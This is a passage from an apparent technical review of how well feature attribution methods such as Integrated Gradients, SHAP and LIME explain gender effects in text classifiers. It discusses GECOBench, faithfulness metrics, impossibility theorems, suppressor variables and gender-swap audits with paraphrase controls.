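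*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that researchers can trust answers derived from artificial data only when they also build the model by hand. Trained models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so the data alone can't show which words a particular model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise, developed by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers plant a known word as a shortcut to the label, check that the trained model uses it, and only then test whether attribution methods rank it near the top.

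### What GECOBench found

Wilming and colleagues trained BERT on GECO to different depths, and also trained a small model with a single attention layer and no earlier training on other text. Each model was trained five times with different random seeds. These are the average accuracies:

| What was trained on GECO | All gendered words | Subject only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Classifier head | 98.7% | 90.2% |
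| Head, plus embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Head, plus fine-tuned embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Head, plus fine-tuned embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small one-layer model, from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

They then compared eight attribution methods: plain gradients, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and Gradient SHAP. For BERT, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25 on the subject-only variant but often exceeded 0.25 on the other variant. Integrated Gradients consistently did best, and LIME and Gradient SHAP also ranked near the top.

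Random scores have an average mass accuracy equal to the fraction of words that are right, so 0.25 can be better than chance even though it sounds very low. In a 20-word sentence, that average is 0.10 with two gendered words and 0.20 with four, so part of the improvement on the second variant would occur even with random scores.

The highest scores in the BERT experiments came from a procedure that doesn't use the model. It measures each word's importance by how strongly the word's occurrence is associated with the label across the dataset. Because this measure doesn't depend on BERT, it can't be faithful to the model, so a high mass accuracy doesn't by itself show that a method identifies what a classifier uses.

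### Traces of earlier training

Wilming and colleagues also asked whether gender associations from BERT's earlier training affect the scores. On the variant in which all gendered words change, mass accuracy was higher when they had retrained or fine-tuned the embeddings than when they had trained only the head. Classification accuracy was at least 98.7 per cent in every case, so task performance explains little of the difference. For the small model without earlier training, mass accuracy was much higher than for BERT, and input times gradient came close to the procedure based on word associations. They conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias and that this bias draws scores away from the right words.

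This is plausible, but the comparisons change other things too. The small model is far simpler than BERT, with one attention layer and 64 numbers per embedding, and simpler models may be easier to explain. Fine-tuning the embeddings and attention layers together helped less than fine-tuning the embeddings alone, but that result is hard to interpret. According to the 2024 version, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 2,000 times lower when the attention layers were included, so the embeddings may have hardly changed.

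Mass accuracy also does not distinguish between wrong words. In one example sentence, input times gradient gave a high score to the name "Bella", which could well reflect an association between the name and women. But several methods gave some of the score to the full stop, which is more likely to be noise. To identify bias from earlier training, researchers would need to show that the misplaced scores fall mainly on words with gender associations, and that replacing those words changes the model's output.

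### Explanation quality for female and male sentences

GECOBench averages over female and male sentences. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues asked whether explanations are equally good for both. They applied plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, each with and without an extra multiplication by the input, as well as LIME and SHAP. The five models were BERT, the smaller TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, a model trained on texts with altered gender references to reduce bias.

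They used both variants of GECO, with female and male forms only, and two other datasets, Stereotypes and COMPAS. For Stereotypes, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,675 pairs of sentences, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The classifier had to decide whether each sentence expressed a common stereotype about that gender. COMPAS is a table of criminal records, which they converted to short texts with reoffending as the label. Its female and male texts are not paired.

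Seven measures covered three aspects of quality. Four measures, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their "soft" versions, test faithfulness by removing words or parts of their embeddings. Sparsity and the Gini index measure how concentrated the scores are on a few words, and sensitivity measures how much the scores change after a tiny change to the input.

For each combination of dataset, model, method and measure, Dhaini and colleagues trained the model five times and compared the female and male texts after each run. Including a further experiment on models trained from scratch, they made 5,040 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4 per cent of them, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. In 54.8 per cent it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which they considered large enough to matter.

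| Method | Comparisons with a significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---:|
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 60% |
| SHAP | 59% |
| LIME | 57% |
| Plain gradients | 51.3% |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 51.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 49% |

The dataset mattered more than the method. With the soft measures, more than 95 per cent of comparisons on GECO were significant, compared with less than 40 per cent on COMPAS and less than 20 per cent on Stereotypes. The ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency fell less, to 63 and 71.5 per cent.

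Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret for other reasons. RoBERTa's error rates on COMPAS imply that it gave everyone the same label, so a method had little to explain. On Stereotypes, most of TinyBERT's effect sizes were identical to two decimal places in all five runs, so the runs were probably not independent, although each counts separately towards the 5,040.

### Are the methods responsible?

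The differences could have come from gender bias that the models had acquired in their earlier training. To rule this out, Dhaini and colleagues gave BERT and GPT-2 random starting weights and trained them on GECO alone. The differences remained. According to their tables, the share of significant comparisons on GECO was 82 per cent for BERT both with and without earlier training, and for GPT-2 it was 86 per cent with and 84 per cent without. They conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the differences, though their introduction calls the methods the main influence.

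The experiment is good evidence that earlier training isn't necessary for the differences. It doesn't follow that the methods cause them, because a model trained on balanced data can still process the two genders differently. Take a classifier whose logit for "female" is

4·she − 2

"She was here" gets a score of 2 and "He was here" gets −2, so the classifier labels both correctly, with a probability of 0.88 each. But it has learned to detect only "she", and it predicts "male" whenever that word is absent, whether or not "he" appears.

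Replacing "she" with a mask token lowers the probability of "female" from 0.88 to 0.12, but replacing "he" leaves the probability of "male" at 0.88. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.76 for the female sentence and 0 for the male one, even though the data are balanced and the calculation is exact. Shapley values give "she" a score of 4 for "female" and "he" a score of 0 for "male", and both scores are faithful to this classifier.

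### Evidence for defaults

Several studies of language models and translation systems suggest that such defaults occur. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied how an older type of neural network predicts pronouns. They found that the model's weights encoded "masculine" as the default, while the gender information in word embeddings mattered mainly for feminine phrases. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports that translation models often choose the masculine form for a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence contains "she".

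Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, examined a system that translates English speech into French and has to choose a gender for words describing the speaker. They removed the parts of the recording with the highest attribution scores. Removing the top 5 per cent turned more than 70 per cent of feminine forms into masculine ones, counting only cases where the system still produced one of the two forms. The share of masculine forms that became feminine levelled off at about 30 per cent. They conjecture that the masculine form may be a default with no particular cue to remove, though the two rates were closer in another type of model.

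All of these systems learned from ordinary text or speech, in which men are often overrepresented. A model trained only on GECO would not learn a male default this way, but it could still end up with either gender as its default by chance. The results for GPT-2 fit this explanation. With plain gradients on the GECO variant in which all gendered words change, comprehensiveness differed significantly between female and male sentences in all five runs. The effect size averaged about half a standard deviation, but its standard deviation across runs was 3.28, which is possible only if the direction reversed in at least one run.

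Dhaini and colleagues observe that, for the faithfulness measures, different methods usually agree on which gender has the better explanations in a given model. They take this as a sign that the direction depends more on the model than on the method. This would be expected if each model had its own default. But they also report that some directions were similar with and without earlier training, which chance alone wouldn't explain. One possible cause is that "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his" in English, so even perfectly balanced sentences contain fewer distinct feminine words.

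### Different classes, different questions

On GECO, gender is the class. Dhaini and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the correct class, which is "female" for one sentence of a pair and "male" for the other. The two sentences of a Stereotypes pair also have opposite labels. A difference in quality could therefore come from the class being explained rather than the gender of the words.

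In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on a task unrelated to gender, deciding whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Causal texts contain signals such as "because", whereas non-causal texts are recognisable only by the lack of such signals. Attribution methods more often gave the highest score to punctuation and function words such as "the" in non-causal texts, although the classifiers were almost always right about both classes.

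Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied the same problem in image recognition. A model may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, but a picture of a setter has no spaniel's snout to score. To solve this, they also explain the class "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout gets a negative score. The same approach works for the toy classifier. Explaining "male" for "She was here" gives "she" a score of −4, which shows that the classifier calls a sentence male when "she" is absent.

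If the baseline is the swapped sentence instead of the masked one, "she" gets 4 for "female" and "he" gets 4 for "male", and the inequality disappears. The scores of 4 and 0 therefore depend on both the model's default and the decision to compare each sentence with a masked one. In this sense the methods do contribute to the inequality, but that doesn't make them less accurate for men. Hase and colleagues found that a model's output for masked words can depend on its random starting weights, which would also explain why the direction of the inequality can reverse between runs.

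The results for RoBERTa on GECO are the clearest evidence that the methods themselves contribute to the differences. LIME and SHAP produced a significant difference in 39 of 40 comparisons on the two measures of how concentrated the scores are, while the four gradient-based methods did so in 8 of 80. The trained models and the sentences were the same, so the choice of method must have mattered. However, LIME and SHAP may still be detecting a real default in the model, because they run it on texts with missing words and most gradient methods don't.

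In another experiment, Kamp and colleagues isolated the effect of the method more directly by training models on random sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no token or position could help predict the label. Plain gradients still tended to favour certain positions, usually more strongly than other methods did for the same models. This shows that an attribution method can itself be biased, but not that it is biased towards "she" or "he". In most gender-swapped pairs both pronouns are in the same position, so a bias towards certain positions should largely cancel out.

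### What the significance test counts

Dhaini and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares all the female texts with all the male ones and ignores which sentences form a pair. Ignoring the pairs is necessary for COMPAS but discards useful information in the other datasets. It probably didn't inflate the number of significant results, since it usually makes a consistent difference harder to detect.

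A more serious limitation is that each test uses a single trained model. With about 320 test sentences of each gender on GECO, even a modest quirk of that model can produce a highly statistically significant difference. Such a result shows that explanations differ for this model, but not that the method generally favours one gender. To show a general bias, researchers would need to find a difference in the same direction across many training runs. They could also apply the methods to a hand-built model that treats "she" and "he" symmetrically, where any difference in the scores would have to come from the method.

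### Unequal quality within a pair

Whatever its cause, unequal explanation quality complicates the comparison of scores across a gender-swapped pair. Suppose a sentiment classifier treats both genders alike. "She" and "he" each add 0.5 to the logit for "negative", and "furious" adds 2. An attribution method gives "she" 90 per cent of its true contribution but "he" only 60 per cent, and completeness forces the remainder onto "furious":

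| | she / he | furious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| She was furious | 0.45 | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| He was furious | 0.30 | 2.20 | 2.5 |
| Attribution difference | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

The classifier does not distinguish between women and men, but an auditor could misread the result as a hidden bias whose two effects cancel.

The size of such errors in practice is unknown. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in comprehensiveness can't be converted into an error in the score of "she", because comprehensiveness depends on the scores of many words. Dhaini and colleagues advise practitioners to check explanation quality separately for each group. For a gender-swapped pair, that check should compute scores for the same class in both sentences and, if the auditor can retrain the model, repeat this over several training runs.

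### From gender labels to sentiment

None of these experiments tested sentiment, where gendered words should make little or no difference and some of the problems would be smaller. "She was furious" and "He was furious" should have the same label, so a researcher can explain the same class for both, and a default gender no longer coincides with a default class. Dhaini and colleagues found the most differences on GECO, where gender is the label, and suggest that the amount of disparity depends on how strongly gender influences the prediction.

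Measuring the gendered word's contribution would be harder in sentiment analysis, however. On GECO, that word is the main evidence for the label. In sentiment analysis, a pronoun may change the output by less than a percentage point, as in the BERT models that Wang and colleagues tested on toxic comments. Integrated Gradients' good results on GECO show that it can often find a decisive word, but not that it can measure a tiny contribution in a sentence with a word like "furious". Since most methods placed more than three quarters of the score on the wrong words in the subject-only variant, a small score for "she" in a sentiment classifier could easily be noise.

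Wilming and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to more complex tasks. They warn that in sentiment analysis or toxicity detection, attribution methods might highlight gendered words because of bias rather than their importance to the meaning. A developer then couldn't tell whether the scores reflect a flaw in the model or an artefact of the data.

Planting a gender shortcut in a sentiment dataset would be a closer test. Researchers could make "she" more common in negative training texts and use gender swaps to confirm that the trained classifier uses the word. They could then vary the strength of the association to find the smallest effect that each method can detect. Brandl and colleagues planted a similar shortcut by making all the nurses in their training data women, but that shortcut was too strong to show how small an effect a method can detect.

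## What mathematics and faithfulness tests say about the scores

Tests on data with known answers cover only the methods and models that the researchers chose, so a poor result doesn't show whether another method would do better. A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a class that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a feature's score alone can't guarantee anything about how the output responds when that feature changes.

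### The impossibility theorems

The theorems apply to attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

A further assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Another is that the model belongs to a flexible family, meaning that for any model in the family, there are others that behave the same way near the input but follow different piecewise linear functions farther away. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this.

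A model with a single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the feature be 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then fixes its score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Output if the feature rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rises steadily with slope 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| Rises with slope 2 until 0.75, then falls with slope 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
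| Rises with slope 2 until 0.5, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |

Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any score and any behaviour close to the input, some model in the family has both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If the output depends on only one of them, the method must score that feature as if the others did not exist.

They state the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the scores. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all. The test's sensitivity is its probability of detecting a response when there is one, and its specificity is its probability of finding none when there is none, each for the model on which the test does worst. Then

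specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no test based on these scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

A worst-case limit reveals little about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the true direction of the effect in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at finding which direction would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. None of the datasets contained text.

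### Direct queries and the gender swap

The theorems restrict someone who sees only the scores. Running the model on changed inputs avoids the restriction, because the outputs on those inputs are exactly what the user wants to know. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that n runs at random nearby values can achieve a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of runs needed rises steeply when many features can change together. For ten features and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

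A gender swap is a much easier case because there is usually only one alternative to try, and the score gap directly measures the effect of the swap.

The score of "she" provides no such guarantee, because with a masked baseline it doesn't depend on how the classifier treats "he". Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorems for continuous features but note that the proof also works for features with more than a few distinct values. A position in a text can hold any token in the vocabulary, so the result should apply to words too.

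Scoring both sentences recovers the gap between the classifier's outputs only because the calculation includes running the classifier on the swapped copy. The theorems don't guarantee that each word's share of the gap predicts how a further edit would change the output.

Trained classifiers may still be more predictable than the worst case. In tests by Wang and colleagues, mean-based Integrated Gradients scores carried some information about the effects of race swaps in BERT but almost none in Qwen3-4B, so an auditor can't rely on them for a new model.

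Other proofs concern features that tend to occur together, as "she" and "her" do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. Equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them and put every pair of features in order. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. For example, if one training run produces a classifier that relies on "she" and another produces one that relies on "her", a faithful ranking has to change between them, even though both classifiers react to gender. A single score for all the gendered words in a sentence would be less affected by this difference.

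### Using a word and learning from it

A high score can also mislead when it describes the model correctly. Suppressor variables, which may explain some of the misplaced scores on GECO, are features unrelated to the label that help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed them with two features:

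x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The label z is 1 or −1, the first feature is z + η, and the second is η, where η is noise. Although the second feature is only noise, subtracting it from the first recovers the label exactly.

To put this in terms of gender, imagine a classifier that reads recommendation letters and predicts whether a candidate is strong (1) or weak (−1). Suppose that women and men are equally able, but referees write more warmly about women. The warmth of a letter equals the candidate's ability plus 1 for a woman, or minus 1 for a man. Warmth alone can't separate a strong man from a weak woman, since both have a value of 0. If gender is coded as 1 for women and −1 for men, the formula "warmth minus gender" classifies everyone correctly. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give these scores:

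| Candidate | Warmth | Gender | Output | Score of warmth | Score of gender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong woman | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Strong man | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak woman | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weak man | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Gender receives the entire score for the strong man and the weak woman. It also counts against every woman and in favour of every man, which looks like plain discrimination. A gender swap also suggests discrimination, since changing the strong woman's letter into an equally warm one about a man raises the output from 1 to 3.

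Both measurements correctly show that the classifier uses gender. It would be wrong to conclude that gender predicts ability in the data or that the classifier underrates women, since it judges all four candidates correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes more generally that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove that attribute's influence from other features.

Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores for a more general version with correlated random noise. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Choosing only the top-ranked feature would not help, because the suppressor can outrank the informative feature. With a correlation of −0.8 between the noise in the two features, the suppressor's weight could be about 0.9 and the informative feature's about 0.4. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all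 used statistics from the data. One of them scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, and that covariance is zero for gender in the letter example.

An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same weakness in many methods, including relevance propagation. It cautioned that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between applications.

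As with GECO, whether such a score is an error depends on what it is meant to describe, the data or the model. Wilming and colleagues judge scores by the data, so by their standard gender should score zero in the letter example. But a zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses gender.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To find out whether scores reflect what a model uses, researchers usually remove words and watch the prediction. Let p(x) be the predicted probability of the class for the full text and r the set of highest-scoring tokens. The two standard measures are

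comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If a method is faithful, removing the tokens it scores as most important should damage the prediction (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve it (low sufficiency). The results depend on how many tokens are removed or kept, so researchers often average over several sizes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

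In the original toy classifier, "She was furious" has a probability of 0.97. If a method ranks "furious" first, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.09. If it ranks "she" first, comprehensiveness is 0.09 and sufficiency is 0.35. The method that ranks "furious" first therefore does better on both measures, as it should. But Shapley values and occlusion get identical results because they rank the words in the same order, even though Shapley values give "she" 1.0 and occlusion gives it 1.5. These tests don't check the size of that score, which matters for studying gender bias.

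The raw values also depend on how far the prediction can fall. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes normalised versions, which compare the change with the one caused by replacing the whole text with zeros. In the toy example, the classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.5, so the largest possible fall is 0.47, and removing "furious" causes 74 per cent of that fall. The paper also introduces "soft" versions of the measures, which use the size of every token's score as well as the ranking.

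*ReAGent* (2024) describes the procedure for the soft versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, which set randomly chosen numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole tokens. If a token's score is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 90 per cent of its numbers are kept in the sufficiency test and about 10 per cent in the comprehensiveness test. In principle, this makes the difference between scores of 1.0 and 1.5 matter. It also creates a new kind of unnatural input, because an embedding with half its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

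Removal tests measure how much a classifier uses a feature, not whether the feature carries information about the label. Wilming and colleagues showed that a simple version of such a test also assigns importance to suppressor variables. In the letter example, a method that correctly gave gender a score would pass, while a method designed to ignore suppressors could fail.

### Fluent replacements

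When a faithfulness test masks or removes words, as occlusion does, the probability may fall because an important word is gone or because the remaining text is strange. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, propose replacing the words with fluent alternatives. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a chosen label. The test masks the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens, fills the gaps with the editor so that the text fits the opposite label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. If it doesn't, the test raises the masked share in steps of 10 points, up to 50 per cent. The attribution method that needs the fewest changes counts as the most faithful.

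They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model from Google, one fine-tuned for each task and one trained only to follow instructions. They called an altered text unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 per cent of ordinary texts. For the instruction-following version, mask tokens made 93 to 99 per cent of the film-review sentences unnatural, while the editors' replacements made only 1 to 11 per cent unnatural. For the fine-tuned version, the share was at most 2.3 per cent with any kind of replacement. This doesn't prove that masks are harmless for fine-tuned classifiers, because a model that has become less sensitive to odd text may still classify it arbitrarily.

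The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, with one of the three editors, before the label changed or the limit was reached:

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDb | Fine-tuned, news topics | Instruction-following, SST-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
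| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's comparison, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP were barely distinguishable from random choice, which fits what Bilodeau and colleagues found for other kinds of data. However, the comparison put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage by using a baseline of zeros and only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

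They acknowledge that an editor may change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the scores. Like the other tests on film reviews, this one mainly concerns the words that decide the label. A gender swap is itself a fluent replacement, and it tests the gendered word directly.

### How the replacement decides the winner

The value that replaces a removed feature can determine which attribution method looks best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) showed this for image classifiers in *Back to the Baseline*. They used a test called Deletion, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. They compared more than 15 attribution methods using 11 replacements, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement.

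In a linear model, replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the feature's value doesn't affect the change. Picard and colleagues proved that, for such a model, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal with zeros, while plain gradients are optimal with uniform noise. Neither replacement is obviously the right one.

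A related test, Insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80 per cent of the score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues suspect that the test mainly gives high scores to methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

Although they didn't test text, their result strengthens the suspicion that Enguehard's masking test favoured the mask token as a baseline for Integrated Gradients. Wang and colleagues found no clear link in BERT between a method's faithfulness and how well it detects bias, so even a fair test of faithfulness would not identify the best method for detecting bias.

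### The dispute over attention

The field's best-known argument about faithfulness was over attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported two experiments, mostly on text classifiers. In the first, attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and occlusion scores, which agreed well with each other. In the second, they could shuffle a trained model's attention weights, or search for very different ones, and still get almost the same prediction. They concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation.

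Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and disputed the second. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, so replacing the weights by hand disconnects them from the rest of the model. The search was also loosely constrained, because it chose new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and many sets of 179 weights can produce the same single probability. They added that one prediction can have several valid explanations.

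Their own experiments gave mixed support to attention. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights for all words was almost as accurate as one with learned weights (F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them), so the learned weights could explain little of the model's accuracy there. Another experiment used the learned weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On hospital records of diabetes, this network reached an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights and 0.503 for weights trained to differ from the originals while keeping the predictions similar. The learned weights had therefore captured something useful about the words. But on a second medical task, concerning anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

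These experiments used an older type of network with a single attention layer, so neither side's results apply directly to BERT. Later work has mostly used attention together with other methods. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that attention combined with its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still reports attention scores, but checks them by removing the highest-scoring sentences.

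Attention can reveal little about an outcome. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. When the pull towards the word was strong, average attention to it was 0.011 if the model used the word and 0.012 if the model avoided it. Similar attention to "she" and "he" would therefore be poor evidence that the two words have similar effects. Attention can still be a useful indicator in a particular model, as Wang and colleagues found for race swaps in BERT.

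### Words and positions that methods favour

Some differences between scores come from biases in the methods. To measure these biases, Kamp and colleagues gave BERT and ModernBERT, a newer related model, sequences of 20 tokens in their experiment with random labels and recorded which token each of six methods scored highest. An unbiased method would spread its top scores evenly over words and positions. They measured the departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs.

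For BERT, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the dataset, compared with an average of 0.21 to 0.31 over all six methods. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same average on the third, but more word bias on all three. For instance, on sequences of commas and full stops, Integrated Gradients favoured full stops in ModernBERT. The methods that differed most from the others usually also had the strongest biases, which is some reason to distrust a method that disagrees with the rest.

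Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal any of this, because both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. Kamp and colleagues take this as evidence that the two measures can't detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task.

Word preferences are a greater concern for gender swaps than position preferences, which largely cancel out. A preference for "she" over "he" would appear as an attribution difference in every pair. This study's sequences contained only punctuation marks and the words "table" and "the", so its results do not show how large such a preference would be. Researchers could measure it by training classifiers on gendered sentences with random labels and checking whether one pronoun consistently scores higher. Even then, a difference might come partly from the model, since Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases to a combination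 of method, model and random seed.

### From one text to a group

A score that is accurate for one sentence is weak evidence of how a classifier treats women in general. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* that users have to choose which texts to examine, so they have to suspect a bias before they can look for it. If "she" then receives a high score in one text, that score doesn't show how many other texts the problem affects. It is just as easy to miss a bias, because the effects of a gendered word can cancel in one sentence and not in the next.

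Balkır and colleagues searched the field's main collection of papers and found only a handful that used attribution methods to investigate social bias. Nearly all concerned hate speech, and most showed scores for just a few examples. Averaging scores over many texts would be an improvement, but Balkır and colleagues call for principled ways to do so.

Some biases aren't tied to any single word that a score could highlight. For example, a classifier may make more mistakes about a group because its training data contained few examples of that group. Other biases are visible in the scores but hard to recognise. A hate speech classifier's high score for a slur looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that members of the targeted group use the word among themselves. Models can also be trained so that sensitive words get low scores even though the model still relies on them.

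Balkır and colleagues see a deeper mismatch. Most fairness measures compare outcomes, such as error rates for women and men, whereas attribution scores describe how the model reached a decision. In practice, researchers tend to check whether the model uses words such as "she", and treat a low score as a good sign. Balkır and colleagues compare this with "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a model is fair if it ignores sensitive attributes. If the letter classifier ignored gender and judged by warmth alone, gender would score zero, but the classifier would still rate every woman two points above an equally able man.

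## Control edits and the limits of a word swap

Replacing "she" with "he" shows directly how a classifier responds to that edit, but the edit changes the wording as well as the gender. Language models often respond to harmless changes in wording too. Researchers can check for this with a control edit, a change of similar size that leaves gender alone, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". If the control edit moves the output just as far, the score gap from the gender swap is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

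*Compared to What?* uses the language of causal inference to describe a gender swap as a compound treatment, one that combines the change in gender with a particular way of expressing it. A researcher can turn a male patient into a female one by replacing the pronouns or by editing a line such as "patient gender: male", and the two edits may have different effects. The effect of gender therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies the edit. The paper proposes measuring how much of the effect ordinary rewording could have produced.

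### Gender swaps and paraphrases of medical questions

The researchers began with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. They left out questions for which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They then swapped the gendered words in each question and, separately, paraphrased one of its sentences. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, answered every version:

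| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Only the larger model changed significantly more answers after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, and the difference was 1.4 percentage points. Without the paraphrases, an auditor would have concluded that the smaller model was twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one.

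Comparing a gender swap with a control paraphrase is fair only if both change a similar share of the text. In a test on clinical case descriptions, paraphrases that changed 5 per cent of the tokens altered 6 per cent of the answers to one question, while paraphrases that changed 60 per cent altered 14 per cent. The researchers therefore measured the share of tokens that each gender swap changed. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original, with up to 50 attempts, until the share of tokens changed was within half a percentage point of that target. If every attempt failed, they kept the closest one that didn't exceed the target. In one description of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed only one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

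Because a count of changed answers misses smaller shifts, the researchers preferred measures that use the answer probabilities for each text, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σₖ P(k) · log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ · Σₖ Q(k) · log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.02. Each text then has a divergence for the swap and another for the paraphrase, and the researchers subtract one from the other:

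Δᵢ = JSD(original, gender swap) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

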